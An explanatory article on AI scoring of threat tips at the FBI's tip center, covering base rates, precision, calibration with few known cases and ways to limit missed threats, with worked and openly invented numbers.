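# AI Triage of Threat Reports When Real Threats Are Rare and Misses Are Catastrophic

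## What threat triage is and where AI enters it

Threat triage is the sorting of incoming reports or signals by how urgently, if at all, someone should act on them. Police tip lines triage phone calls and web forms, security agencies triage intelligence leads, and AI companies such as OpenAI triage user conversations that their software has flagged. The word comes from medicine, where a triage nurse decides which patient the doctor sees first. Both jobs exist because more cases arrive than staff can handle at once. A nurse can examine the patient, but a threat examiner usually has only a few sentences from a third party about a stranger. Nearly all such reports concern people who will never attack anyone.

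Software now does part of this sorting. One of the better-documented cases is the FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia, which takes tips from the US public. The bureau told The Washington Times (2024) that the center receives an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, or about 1.6 million a year. Paul Abbate, then the deputy director, said that more than 7,000 had come in on one day that week. The tips cover terrorism, cybercrime, theft, public corruption and violent crime, so many have nothing to do with a planned attack. A month later Jacqueline Maguire, then the bureau's chief AI officer, put the figure at 4,000 to 5,000 a day, MeriTalk reported. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (2026) reported only "thousands" of tips a week, which is consistent with the 2024 rate of roughly 30,000 a week but too vague to show whether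 it has changed.

### One report from arrival to closure

Suppose someone calls the FBI's National Threat Operations Center to report that a former classmate keeps talking about shooting people at their old school. According to the FBI's *National Threat Operations Center Information Sharing Initiative*, the center answers such calls day and night for all 56 field offices, and also takes tips from a web form, the bureau's social media accounts and private companies. The center turns the call into a short written summary, called a synopsis. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel wrote in May 2026 that AI tools now transcribe the call, draft the synopsis and compare it with other open complaints.

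The FBI's tip database, the Threat Intake Processing System, then scores tips using a model that the bureau lists as "Complaint Lead Value Probability". The Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, described the model in its 2023 inventory of AI systems. The model uses the synopses of calls and the text of electronic tips to estimate the probability that a tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it results in a referral to a partner agency or an entry in Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking threats, or if it contains a threat to life. Lead value is broader than danger, so a good tip about a fraud ring could also score high.

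The score sets the tip's place in the queue. People review the highest-priority tips first, according to an earlier, undated Department of Justice inventory. Abbate also described software that scans tips in advance for threats to life, "through keywords and other mechanisms", according to MeriTalk. An examiner then reads the tip about the classmate and either closes it or passes it on.

A tip that is passed on does not always get a full investigation. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes two levels of FBI inquiry (GAO 2026). In an assessment, agents gather information to find out whether a potential threat warrants an investigation. They need an authorized purpose but no particular factual basis, and they may use only fairly unintrusive methods, such as searching public records. An investigation requires allegations, reports or facts that indicate a possible crime or a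 threat to national security, and agents may then use any lawful method, including undercover operations. A tip with little evidence behind it therefore gets an assessment first, and the FBI can open an investigation only if the assessment finds enough to justify one.

The last step is to close the case or refer it, which means passing it to the police or another outside authority. In work published by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a task team noted that the United States has no national equivalent of a 911 call center for threats to life. The team proposed a regional model in which local centers collect, triage and analyze such reports, send them to the right police force, and give feedback to whoever sent them in. Without feedback, a center that refers the classmate's case may never learn what the police found.

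### Four possible outcomes

A screen can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Each letter in the table stands for the number of reports in its cell.

| | Real threat | Harmless report |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and passed on | Hit (H) | False alarm (F) |
| Not flagged, or flagged and then closed | Miss (M) | Correct set-aside (C) |

The bottom row contains the set-aside reports, which a person or system ranked low, filtered out or closed without further action. Several measures come from the four numbers in the table.

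- The base rate is the share of all incoming reports that concern a real threat: (H + M) / (H + F + M + C).
- Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the screen flags: H / (H + M).
- Specificity is the share of harmless reports that the screen correctly leaves unflagged: C / (C + F).
- Precision is the share of flagged reports that concern a real threat: H / (H + F).
- The elusion rate is the share of set-aside reports that were in fact real threats: M / (M + C).

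A threshold is the score above which a given action follows, such as sending a post to an examiner. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 tips a 2% chance of having lead value, about 20 of them will turn out to have it.

The table can describe one step or the whole chain. If the software flags a real threat and an examiner then closes the report, that counts as a hit for the software but a miss for the chain. In an invented example, the software flags 90 of every 100 real threats and examiners forward 90% of those, so the chain catches 81. A second reader is a person or model that re-examines reports after someone has made a first decision. If a second reader recovers half of the 19 missed threats, the total rises to between 90 and 91. A vendor's figure for the software alone is therefore a poor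 guide to how many threats an agency acts on.

### Ranking, filtering and second reading

AI can do three different jobs in this chain, and each can lose a threat in its own way.

Ranking puts reports in order without removing any, so its safety depends on how far down the queue the staff get. Suppose examiners can read 4,000 tips a day (an invented number) and 4,300 arrive. The 300 with the lowest scores wait. Another 4,300 arrive the next morning, most with higher scores than the leftovers, so the leftovers wait again. After a month, about 9,000 tips are unread, although nobody has decided to discard any of them. On a day with 7,000 arrivals, the same staff would leave 3,000 unread. Delay alone can also cause a miss, as when the caller's classmate plans to act on Tuesday and an examiner doesn't reach the tip until Thursday.

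Filtering closes reports that no person has read. The FBI uses the tip score this way for social media posts that people direct at the bureau. According to the 2023 inventory, the volume of posts means that only those scoring above a threshold go forward for review. A real threat that scores just below the threshold is dropped without any person deciding to drop it. Unless someone samples the discarded posts, the bureau may learn that it missed a threat only after an attack.

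This is hard to reconcile with what officials say in public. Maguire said in October 2024 that "we continue to have a human assess every tip". That fits with the inventory only if a post below the threshold does not count as a tip, or if the practice had changed by then. Patel's remark in 2026 that people alone "would never sift through them all" does not make clear whether an examiner still reads each one. In practice, ranking can have the same effect as filtering, because the lowest-ranked posts go unread if nobody finishes the queue. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* similarly said of investigative triage in general that a tool that clusters or summarizes tips can determine which ones investigators read at all.

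In second reading, AI checks a tip after a person has made a decision about it. Cynthia Kaiser, then a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said at a conference in June 2024 that once a person has flagged a tip one way or another, language models go over the synopsis to see whether the bureau missed something, because "people miss things" (The Washington Times, 2024). Maguire described a related check in which analysts use AI to find tips that colleagues handled differently from similar ones.

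If second reading can only reopen cases, it cannot lose a threat that the first reader caught, but it adds work because it also reopens harmless reports. It may also miss the same threats as the first reader. A model that reads the synopsis cannot notice a detail that the person taking the call left out. If software drafts the synopsis, as Patel says it now does, the software may have left the detail out. Checking for inconsistent handling can find the one tip about a school that an examiner closed while colleagues passed on twenty like it, but it cannot catch the error if examiners wrongly close all twenty-one.

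### What the FBI has disclosed about accuracy

The public evidence on how well the tip score works is limited, and the most informative piece is an email from 2019. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, published in October 2024, drew on documents from a public records request, which indicate that algorithms from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, were running on FBI servers by September 2019. In the email, an FBI IT specialist discussed two tips that the new workflow would have closed. The FBI redacted the word showing how it had originally marked them. The specialist called the sample very small and wrote that more such cases would follow once the system went live. The specialist expected the software to save repeated reviews of "junk tips" but warned colleagues not to "expect the algorithm will catch everything".

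Two tips are too few to estimate an error rate, but the email shows that staff foresaw misses before launch and saw them as a trade-off for a lighter workload. The FBI also redacted a section on "scores", which FedScoop thought might contain figures on the algorithms' performance, and declined to answer questions about the system. The Department of Justice states in both inventory entries that the agency can test the software and monitor or audit its performance, but neither entry gives any results.

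Outside oversight has not filled the gap. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found the FBI in the "early stages" of adopting AI, but the auditors checked compliance with a 2023 defense law, not the accuracy of any tool. The Department of Justice's later inventories cover far more systems, but the department withheld some details of the 2024 edition as sensitive to law enforcement, according to its *AI Inventory* page. The 2025 edition lists 50 FBI uses of AI, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*.

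Nine of those 50 uses are already in operation and labeled "high-impact," which makes risk checks mandatory. By January 2026, the FBI had not completed the checks for any of the nine. Neither FedScoop nor Biometric Update says whether the tip score is one of them. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the department missed the April deadline for the checks and had still posted no update by August, when the FBI's count of approved uses had reached 139.

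Officials credit the system with saving lives. In May 2026 Patel told the podcast host Sean Hannity that the FBI had stopped a "school massacre" in North Carolina because it could triage a tip with AI, and that a tip from private-sector partners had led it to stop a school shooting in New York. In October he said in an interview carried by WRGA's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026) that AI greatly speeds the response to terrorist plots and school shootings. He said tips that once took three days of phone calls to arrive now enter the database immediately.

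The published accounts give no way to check these claims. They omit the schools' names, the tips' scores, and any estimate of when an examiner would have reached the tips without the software. The missing estimate matters most, because a tip that names a school and a gun might go to the top of any queue, even one sorted by hand. Patel's account of the history is also unreliable. He told Hannity that the FBI never used AI before he arrived in 2025, but the bureau's tip-scoring software dates from 2019, and Abbate publicly described its use in 2024, though at what he called a "rudimentary level", according to MeriTalk.

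### How this differs from ordinary classification

Designers of spam filters have three advantages that threat triage lacks. They have millions of examples of spam and of ordinary mail, a mistake in either direction is only a nuisance, and users report errors within hours.

The FBI counted 34 active-shooter incidents in the United States in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report*, a notice from a security network for water utilities. Only some of those can have been preceded by a tip. With so few attacks to learn from, the FBI trained its model on the past decisions of the people who reviewed tips, which are more plentiful. The score therefore estimates what an examiner would have done with a report, not whether the person in it is dangerous. If examiners have habitually closed a certain kind of warning, a model that imitates them well will rank that kind low.

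Misses and false alarms also do unequal harm. A false alarm takes up an examiner's time and may send police to the door of someone who has done nothing, while a miss can end in many deaths. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told FedScoop that such a system might keep pushing tips about certain types of people to the front of the line. False alarms would then fall repeatedly on the same groups.

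Unlike a spam filter's designers, who can count their errors, a tip center can be sure of only some of its errors because it learns outcomes late or never. The classmate in the example might attack two years after an examiner closed the tip, and by then nobody may connect the attack to the tip. If the police visit instead and nothing happens, the visit may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been one to prevent. For this reason, the new section on averted incidents in the FBI's latest active-shooter report calls them "potentially averted".

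People also adapt to screening. Someone who knows that software looks for certain words can avoid them in a public post, and a hoaxer or vengeful neighbor can put them in a false tip to move it up the queue. Phone tips offer less room for evasion, since the dangerous person is usually not the one who writes the report. These are inferences from how such systems work, not documented FBI failures. The risk of evasion is also an argument for secrecy, and US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold investigative techniques when disclosure could help people get around the law. That argument is weaker for accuracy figures than for the workings of the score, because an overall miss rate would help an evader much less than a list of keywords or the threshold would.

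## Why most alarms are false when real threats are rare

The FBI has not published the sensitivity or specificity of its tip score. We can still calculate how a screen with any given sensitivity and specificity would perform, and how accurate it would have to be for most of its flags to be real threats.

Suppose a tip center receives 1,500,000 reports a year, slightly fewer than the FBI's center receives, and 50 of them concern a real threat. The 50 is invented, since nobody knows the true number. The base rate is then 1 in 30,000. Suppose also that the screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

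The screen flags 47 or 48 of the 50 real threats and misses two or three. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 1,499,950 harmless reports, or about 15,000. Precision, the share of flags that are real threats, is 47.5 / 15,047, or about 0.3%. Examiners would receive about 41 flags a day and see a real threat about once every eight days. Most flags are false because the 1% error rate applies to a group about 30,000 times as large as the group of real threats.

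Improving the specificity makes a large difference:

| Specificity | False alarms a year | Precision at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15,000 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 1,500 | 3% |
| 99.99% | 150 | 24% |
| 99.997% | 45 | 51% |

Improving sensitivity hardly changes precision. A screen that caught all 50 threats at 99% specificity would still have a precision of only 0.33%. The number of real threats, which is invented for this example, affects precision more. If 500 of the 1,500,000 reports were real threats, rather than 50, precision at 99% specificity would be about 3%.

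### The same calculation with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged report is real. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

The numerator is the share of all reports that are real and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless and flagged. In the running example, the first share is about 0.00003 and the second is about 0.01, so false alarms outnumber hits by hundreds to one.

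The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a report is real by s / (1 − c), which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. The flag raises the odds from 1 to 29,999 to about 1 to 316, so the report is still almost certainly harmless even though the flag is strong evidence.

### From psychological tests to computer intrusions

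The psychologists Meehl and Rosen gave the classic treatment of this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone would. Readers could seldom check this because test developers almost never reported base rates.

A year later, *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956) restated the argument with examples for clinicians. In one example, 10% of a clinic's patients are psychotic, and a test detects 85% of them but wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 who are not, making 150 errors. A clinician who called nobody psychotic would make only 100. Meehl also gave a general rule for when a test reduces errors. For a disorder that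 fewer than half of patients have, the rule amounts to requiring that more than half of the patients flagged have the disorder. In this example, about 39% do.

He also showed that an improved test can make matters worse. If a change to the test raises the share of real cases detected by 20 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 5, the same clinic makes 20 more correct diagnoses and 45 more wrong ones per 1,000 patients. His extreme example was an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people in eight years without a suicide. He doubted that scoring tests for suicide risk was worth the time of the clinic's skilled staff.

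Total errors are a poor measure of a screen because they give a missed attack the same weight as a wasted hour. By this measure, a tip center should close every report unread, since it would then make 50 errors a year, while the screen in the running example makes about 15,000. Meehl noted in a footnote that his formulas for total errors assume both kinds of error are equally bad, and that anyone who disagrees can insert the number of errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other. The screen produces about 316 false alarms for each threat it catches, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

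Computer security has a similar base rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. One record in 50,000 is then part of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real at that rate. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, at best about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that everyone would then ignore the alarms.

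He based that expectation on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, since he knew of no such experiments in computer security. He compared his requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but he could not tell whether they would do as well outside the test.

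Axelsson therefore advised designers to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, not with the number of harmless events. In the running example, "1% of harmless reports" and "316 false alarms per real threat" describe the same screen, but a manager can see only from the second figure that examiners will spend most of their time on false alarms. He also noted that even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm.

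### What suicide prediction models have achieved

Suicide prediction is a similar problem with a large body of evidence. Suicides are rare, many more people show warning signs than die by suicide, and death records let researchers count a model's misses. The models usually draw on years of medical records, which is far more information than a tip examiner has.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a systematic review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 models from 17 cohort studies of more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of 80% or more, but for most of them, 1% or less of the people they flagged as at risk died by suicide. The reviewers also simulated using such models across whole populations, which US military and private health systems were planning to do.

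Later models have done somewhat better in studies. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 53 studies. In cohort studies of suicide, the models had a sensitivity of 45%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 6%. They missed more than half of the people who died by suicide, and about 16 of every 17 people they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied. The 6% precision depends on a base rate of 0.7%, which is typical of the patient groups in those studies. Spittal and colleagues calculated that a similar model would have a precision of about 0.1% in the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year.

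The choice of sample can greatly change a model's precision. One study in the review tested a model on 390 patients in French emergency departments and reported a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the same as in the running example. Its precision was 97% instead of 0.3% because a quarter of the patients were cases. The researchers had chosen cases and comparison patients separately, which is called a case-control design. A vendor who tests a threat screen on a file that is one-quarter real threats would get a similarly high precision, but that figure would be almost useless for predicting how the screen would perform on a live tip line.

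### Why accuracy and the ROC curve flatter a screen

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The screen in the running example is 99% accurate, but a rule that closes every report is 99.997% accurate and misses every real threat, so accuracy is a useless measure here.

Researchers more often report the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. The curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, as *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* explains for offenders and non-offenders. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

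This definition doesn't include the base rate, so a model can have the same AUC whether half of all reports are real threats or 1 in 30,000. Even with an AUC of 0.99, a randomly chosen harmless report has a 1% chance of outranking a randomly chosen real threat. The running example has about 1,500,000 harmless reports a year, so on average about 15,000 of them would rank above each real threat.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a 2018 study by Simon and colleagues, shows that a model can rank risk well even when most of its alarms are false. Their model for predicting death by suicide after a visit to a mental health specialist had an AUC of 0.861. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the deaths, nearly ten times what chance would give. Yet only 0.26% of the patients in that top group, about 1 in 385, died by suicide within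 90 days.

The choice of measure also explains part of a disagreement between two recent reviews. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 models and identified five that predicted well in tests on new data. The median C index in such tests, a measure closely related to the AUC, was 0.81. Spittal and colleagues also found that the models did well on the AUC, but gave more weight to sensitivity and precision and judged the models too inaccurate for screening. Both reviews rated most of the studies poor or unclear in quality.

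A precision-recall curve takes the base rate into account. It plots precision against recall, another name for sensitivity, at every threshold. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* gives the counts needed to plot points on such a curve. The study tested a model of suicidal behavior on 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed such behavior, and found an AUC of 0.77. Each row below shows a different threshold, from strictest to loosest.

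| Specificity | Patients flagged | Real cases among them | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76 | 1 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 387 | 12 | 23% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 770 | 19 | 37% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1,535 | 33 | 63% | 2.1% |
| 48% | 3,961 | 47 | 90% | 1.2% |

Clinicians would have to follow up more than half of the patients to find 47 of the 52 cases. No threshold in the table gives a precision above about 3%, which readers could not tell from the AUC of 0.77. The strictest threshold has lower precision than the next one, but that row contains only one real case, so the difference could easily be chance.

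A precision-recall curve holds only for the base rate in the data that produced it. A curve from a hospital with many high-risk patients would be too optimistic for a general clinic. A more complex algorithm does not necessarily raise the curve. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* used both kinds of curve to compare random forests, neural networks and simpler models on suicide data from health records, and found no benefit from the added complexity.

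### When low precision is tolerable

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) argues that the right threshold for a prediction tool depends on the clinical setting. Critics often reject suicide prediction because of its low precision, a preoccupation the paper calls inappropriate. A precision of 1% is far too low to justify detaining someone, but it may be high enough to justify a phone call.

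*Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* estimated how accurate a model must be to be cost-effective in US health care. A model used to select patients for contact and follow-up would meet that standard if at least 0.07% of the patients it flagged, or about 1 in 1,400, would otherwise die by suicide. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, the requirement was 0.2%. Several existing models exceeded the required accuracy.

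At 0.3%, the screen in the running example would pass both tests, but the comparison has limits. An unnecessary call from a clinic is still an offer of help, whereas a person may be frightened, humiliated or worse by an unnecessary police visit. The argument works for threat triage if the first response to a flag is one the subject never notices, such as an examiner reading the full report and looking for earlier ones.

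That first response can take little staff time. If an examiner needs ten minutes per report, the 15,000 flags take about 2,500 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. Reading all 1,500,000 reports at the same pace would take 250,000 hours, or nearly 150 jobs. The screen removes 99% of the reading but misses two or three threats. Its low precision becomes a serious problem only if the center acts on flags as if they were findings, or if examiners see so many false alarms that they stop reading carefully.

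### What a second stage adds

Suppose the examiners' check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It passes 90% of the 47.5 real threats that reach it and 5% of the 15,000 false alarms. (The fractions are averages over many years.)

| | Real threats remaining | False alarms remaining | Precision | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 50 | – | 0.003% | 0 |
| After the software | 47.5 | 15,000 | 0.3% | 2.5 |
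| After the examiners | 42.75 | 750 | 5.4% | 7.25 |

Adding the examiners' check raises precision from 0.3% to about 5%, and the police would receive roughly 800 cases a year instead of 15,000. But the total number of real threats missed rises from two or three to about seven, because a report must pass both checks and the examiners never see what the software dropped. A third check as good as the examiners' would raise precision to about 50% and total misses to 11 or 12.

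The calculation assumes that the examiners' error rates are the same for flagged reports as for reports in general, which is probably false. The 15,000 false alarms are the harmless reports that the software rated most dangerous, such as violent song lyrics, dark jokes and malicious tips about a neighbor. If the examiners read the same few sentences as the software, they will misjudge many of the same reports.

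In the extreme case, the second stage copies the first, so it passes everything it receives and precision stays at 0.3%. If the examiners recognize half of the false alarms as harmless, instead of 95%, 7,500 false alarms remain and precision is about 0.6%, far short of the 5% in the table. But because the examiners use the same evidence as the software, they may miss fewer than 10% of the threats it flags, which are likely to be the more obvious ones.

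A second stage therefore helps most when it brings in new information. In the case of the former classmate, an examiner who calls the tipster back, or asks the school whether anyone else has complained, learns something that isn't in the synopsis. For the same reason, to know how well two stages work together, a center has to measure the second on reports the first has flagged, not on a sample of all reports.

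The same doubt applies to suicide screening, where many developers propose that a clinician assess each patient the algorithm flags. Spittal and colleagues found the algorithms no better than traditional risk scales. If the clinician uses such a scale, and it draws on the same medical history as the algorithm, the second assessment may add little.

### How many FBI assessments become investigations

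FBI figures give a rough idea of precision late in a real triage process. GAO counted about 124,000 assessments of specific activities or people that the bureau both opened and closed between 2018 and 2024. About 14% became investigations. FBI officials explained that many leads turn out not to be credible.

Staff had already judged these leads worth an assessment, so the share for all incoming tips must be much lower. The bureau opened about 17,700 such assessments a year, while its tip center alone was receiving about 1.6 million tips a year as of 2024. Even if every assessment had started as a tip to the center, only about 1 tip in 90 would have led to an assessment, and about 1 in 650 to an investigation.

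The 14% is not strictly precision, because an investigation can find nothing and agents can close an assessment of someone who later attacks. Agents opened about 6,800 assessments of threats to life and turned 12% into investigations, slightly less than the overall share, though one might expect the most alarming reports to yield more. One possible reason is that FBI policy generally requires agents to warn an identifiable victim and notify other police forces with jurisdiction. A local force may then take over a real threat, and the FBI's assessment would still count as one that led to no investigation.

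The yield was much higher for assessments that involved sensitive subjects, such as public officials, political candidates, religious organizations or the news media. The FBI turned 48% of these roughly 1,100 assessments into investigations. Agents need extra review and approval to open this kind of assessment, which may keep out weak leads and raise the base rate among the rest. The category also includes threats against officials, which agents may be more willing to investigate.

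## Whether a risk score can be trusted when there are few known cases

If a tip center uses a risk score only to rank reports, dangerous reports just need to score higher than harmless ones. But if the center treats the score as a probability, for example by sending every report above 1 in 1,000 to an examiner, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often reports with that score are real threats.

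A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which report to read first. In the running example, a model that gave every report the base rate of 1 in 30,000 would have this problem, because every report would get the same score. A model can also rank reports well but be poorly calibrated. For example, dividing all of a calibrated model's scores by 100 would make them far too low without changing the ranking.

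### Why the usual measures hide bad scores

Two measures of calibration are common, and lower is better for both. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort reports into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of real threats there. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of reports. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a real threat and 0 for a harmless report.

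Harmless reports are so numerous that they largely determine both measures. Suppose a model gives 10,000 of the 1,500,000 reports a score of 10%, but only 0.1% of those 10,000 are real threats, and it scores all the other reports correctly. Its highest scores are a hundred times too high, yet its calibration error is only 0.0007, which looks excellent.

The Brier score also barely separates a useless model from a superb one. The useless model that gives every report the base rate has a Brier score of 0.000033. A superb model that picks out 50 reports, half of them real threats, gives each a 50% chance, and puts the rest close to zero would score 0.000025. A table rounded to four decimal places would show 0.0000 for both.

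Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, showed that two methods can have the same Brier score even when one estimates risk less accurately. They used simulated data, so they knew every record's true probability. The average risk was 0.22%. In one comparison, the typical error was 0.02 percentage points for one method and 0.15 for another, but both had a Brier score of 0.00213.

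*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) proposes a "Rare-Case Calibration Error" for medical software, which measures calibration only on patients with rare conditions. It argues that ordinary training neglects these patients because it weights every record equally. A center could use the same measure on groups of reports it can identify in advance, such as tips about schools. The measure would not work on the group of real threats, because every report in that group is real, so even a well-calibrated score of 0.3% would look far too low.

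### How many real cases a check needs

To check a score of 1 in 1,000, a center has to collect reports with that score and count how many were real. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly its square root. With 100 real cases, the standard deviation is about 10, so the 95% margin of error is about 20% either way.

| Real cases found | Margin of error (95%) | Reports needed at a score of 1 in 1,000 |
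|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% | 10,000 |
| 25 | ±39% | 25,000 |
| 100 | ±20% | 100,000 |
| 400 | ±10% | 400,000 |

The center in the running example receives 50 real threats a year. If they were spread evenly over ten score bands, each band would gain five a year and take 20 years to reach 100. By then the center would have replaced the model several times.

A score band can contain real threats even if a center checks many of its reports and finds none. If the center checks 3,000 reports and none is real, the true rate in that band could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

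### Correcting a model for rare events

The political scientists King and Zeng faced a similar shortage of cases in the study of war, which they describe in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). One of their datasets had 303,814 records, each for one pair of countries in one year, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. They showed that logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, underestimates how likely rare events are.

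First, a handful of real cases seldom includes the least typical ones. The model therefore draws the line between real and harmless too close to the typical cases, and treats borderline ones as harmless. In a simple model with one explanatory variable, King and Zeng estimated the resulting error in the constant term, which sets the overall level of risk, as

error ≈ (m − 0.5) / (n × m × (1 − m))

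where n is the number of records and m the average probability. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of real cases. With 50 real cases, the model understates the odds by about 1%, and with five, by about 10%. Adding harmless records hardly helps.

Second, the usual calculation treats the model's estimates as exact. King and Zeng recommend adding a correction to each probability p:

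correction = (0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V

Here V is the variance of the estimated log-odds for that record. When V is 0.5, the odds could easily be off by a factor of two. If p is 0.001, the correction is then about 0.00025, which raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.

In simulations with 20,000 records, of which about 30 were real cases, the standard and corrected methods still differed by about 54 percentage points in their estimates of how much riskier one kind of record was than another (the relative risk). The corrections remove a known bias but add no information, so a center with 50 known threats still has only those 50 cases to estimate risk from.

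### Correcting for harmless reports left out of training

Developers often train a model on all the real cases and a small random sample of the harmless ones. This saves computing time and keeps some models from labeling nearly every case harmless. King and Zeng advised that collecting more than two to five times as many harmless cases as real ones seldom helps much.

A model trained this way overestimates risk, because real cases are far more common in its training data than in the incoming reports. If developers keep a share β of the harmless reports, they multiply the odds of a real threat by 1/β. Multiplying the model's odds by β undoes this. Written for probabilities, with q as the model's output, the correction is

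p = βq / (βq − q + 1)

Phelps and colleagues credit this formula to Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*. With β = 0.001, so that one harmless report in 1,000 stays in the training data, it gives:

| Model's output (q) | Corrected probability (p) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |

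An examiner who saw the uncorrected score of 90% would think an attack was likely, when the chance is less than 1 in 100. The correction never changes the order of the reports, so a center that only ranks them doesn't need it.

The formula requires a known β, and there is no single β if the real cases come from ten years of national files and the harmless ones from a month at one center. King and Zeng's version for logistic models instead uses the true base rate, which no tip center knows. They suggest entering a plausible range of base rates to get a range of probabilities.

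The formula also assumes that the model fits its training data well. When Phelps and colleagues simulated a model whose outputs were too extreme, the typical error after correction was 0.88 percentage points, four times the average risk of 0.22%. In the same test, fitting a flexible curve from the model's log-odds to the actual outcomes cut the error to about 0.04 points, but even the smaller of their two calibration sets had 100,000 records and about 220 real cases. The center in the running example would need more than four years to receive that many threats.

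Another option is to report a rank instead of a probability. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of software that looks for a rare heart condition, recommends reporting where a recording ranks against a fixed reference set, partly because base rates differ between hospitals and a probability that is right at one is wrong at another. For a tip center, "in the top 0.1% of reports" would be easier to defend than "a 2% chance of an attack". A rank is enough to decide which reports to read first, but not whether the danger justifies a police visit.

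### Setting a limit on misses directly

A center could also skip the probabilities and require only that the screen miss few real threats. Suppose the center has 50 known threats that the developers did not use in training, and it sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the next threat resembles those 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when they are all ranked by score. The chance that it ranks last, and so falls below the threshold, is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

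Conformal risk control sets the highest threshold that keeps (misses among known threats + 1) / (known threats + 1) within a chosen limit. The method works with any model and any pattern of scores, but with 50 known threats it cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%.

Even that figure is an average over many possible sets of 50 known threats. For its own threshold, the center can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is no more than 5.8%. A related method, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, gives this kind of guarantee for a single threshold. At that confidence level, the center would need 299 known threats to guarantee a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 for one below 0.1%.

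Neither method limits false alarms. If one of the 50 known threats was a vague tip that scored near the bottom, the threshold drops to that level and examiners have to read almost every report.

The guarantee also has to hold for real threats separately. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) tested conformal methods on drug-discovery data and found that a guarantee can hold across all cases together while the method falls short on the rare class. The study's remedy is to calibrate each class separately, as the 50-threat calculation above does.

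### Extrapolating beyond the known cases

In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) tried to get the miss rate below the limit of one divided by the number of known cases. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record, and set the threshold a safety margin beyond the most extreme known case.

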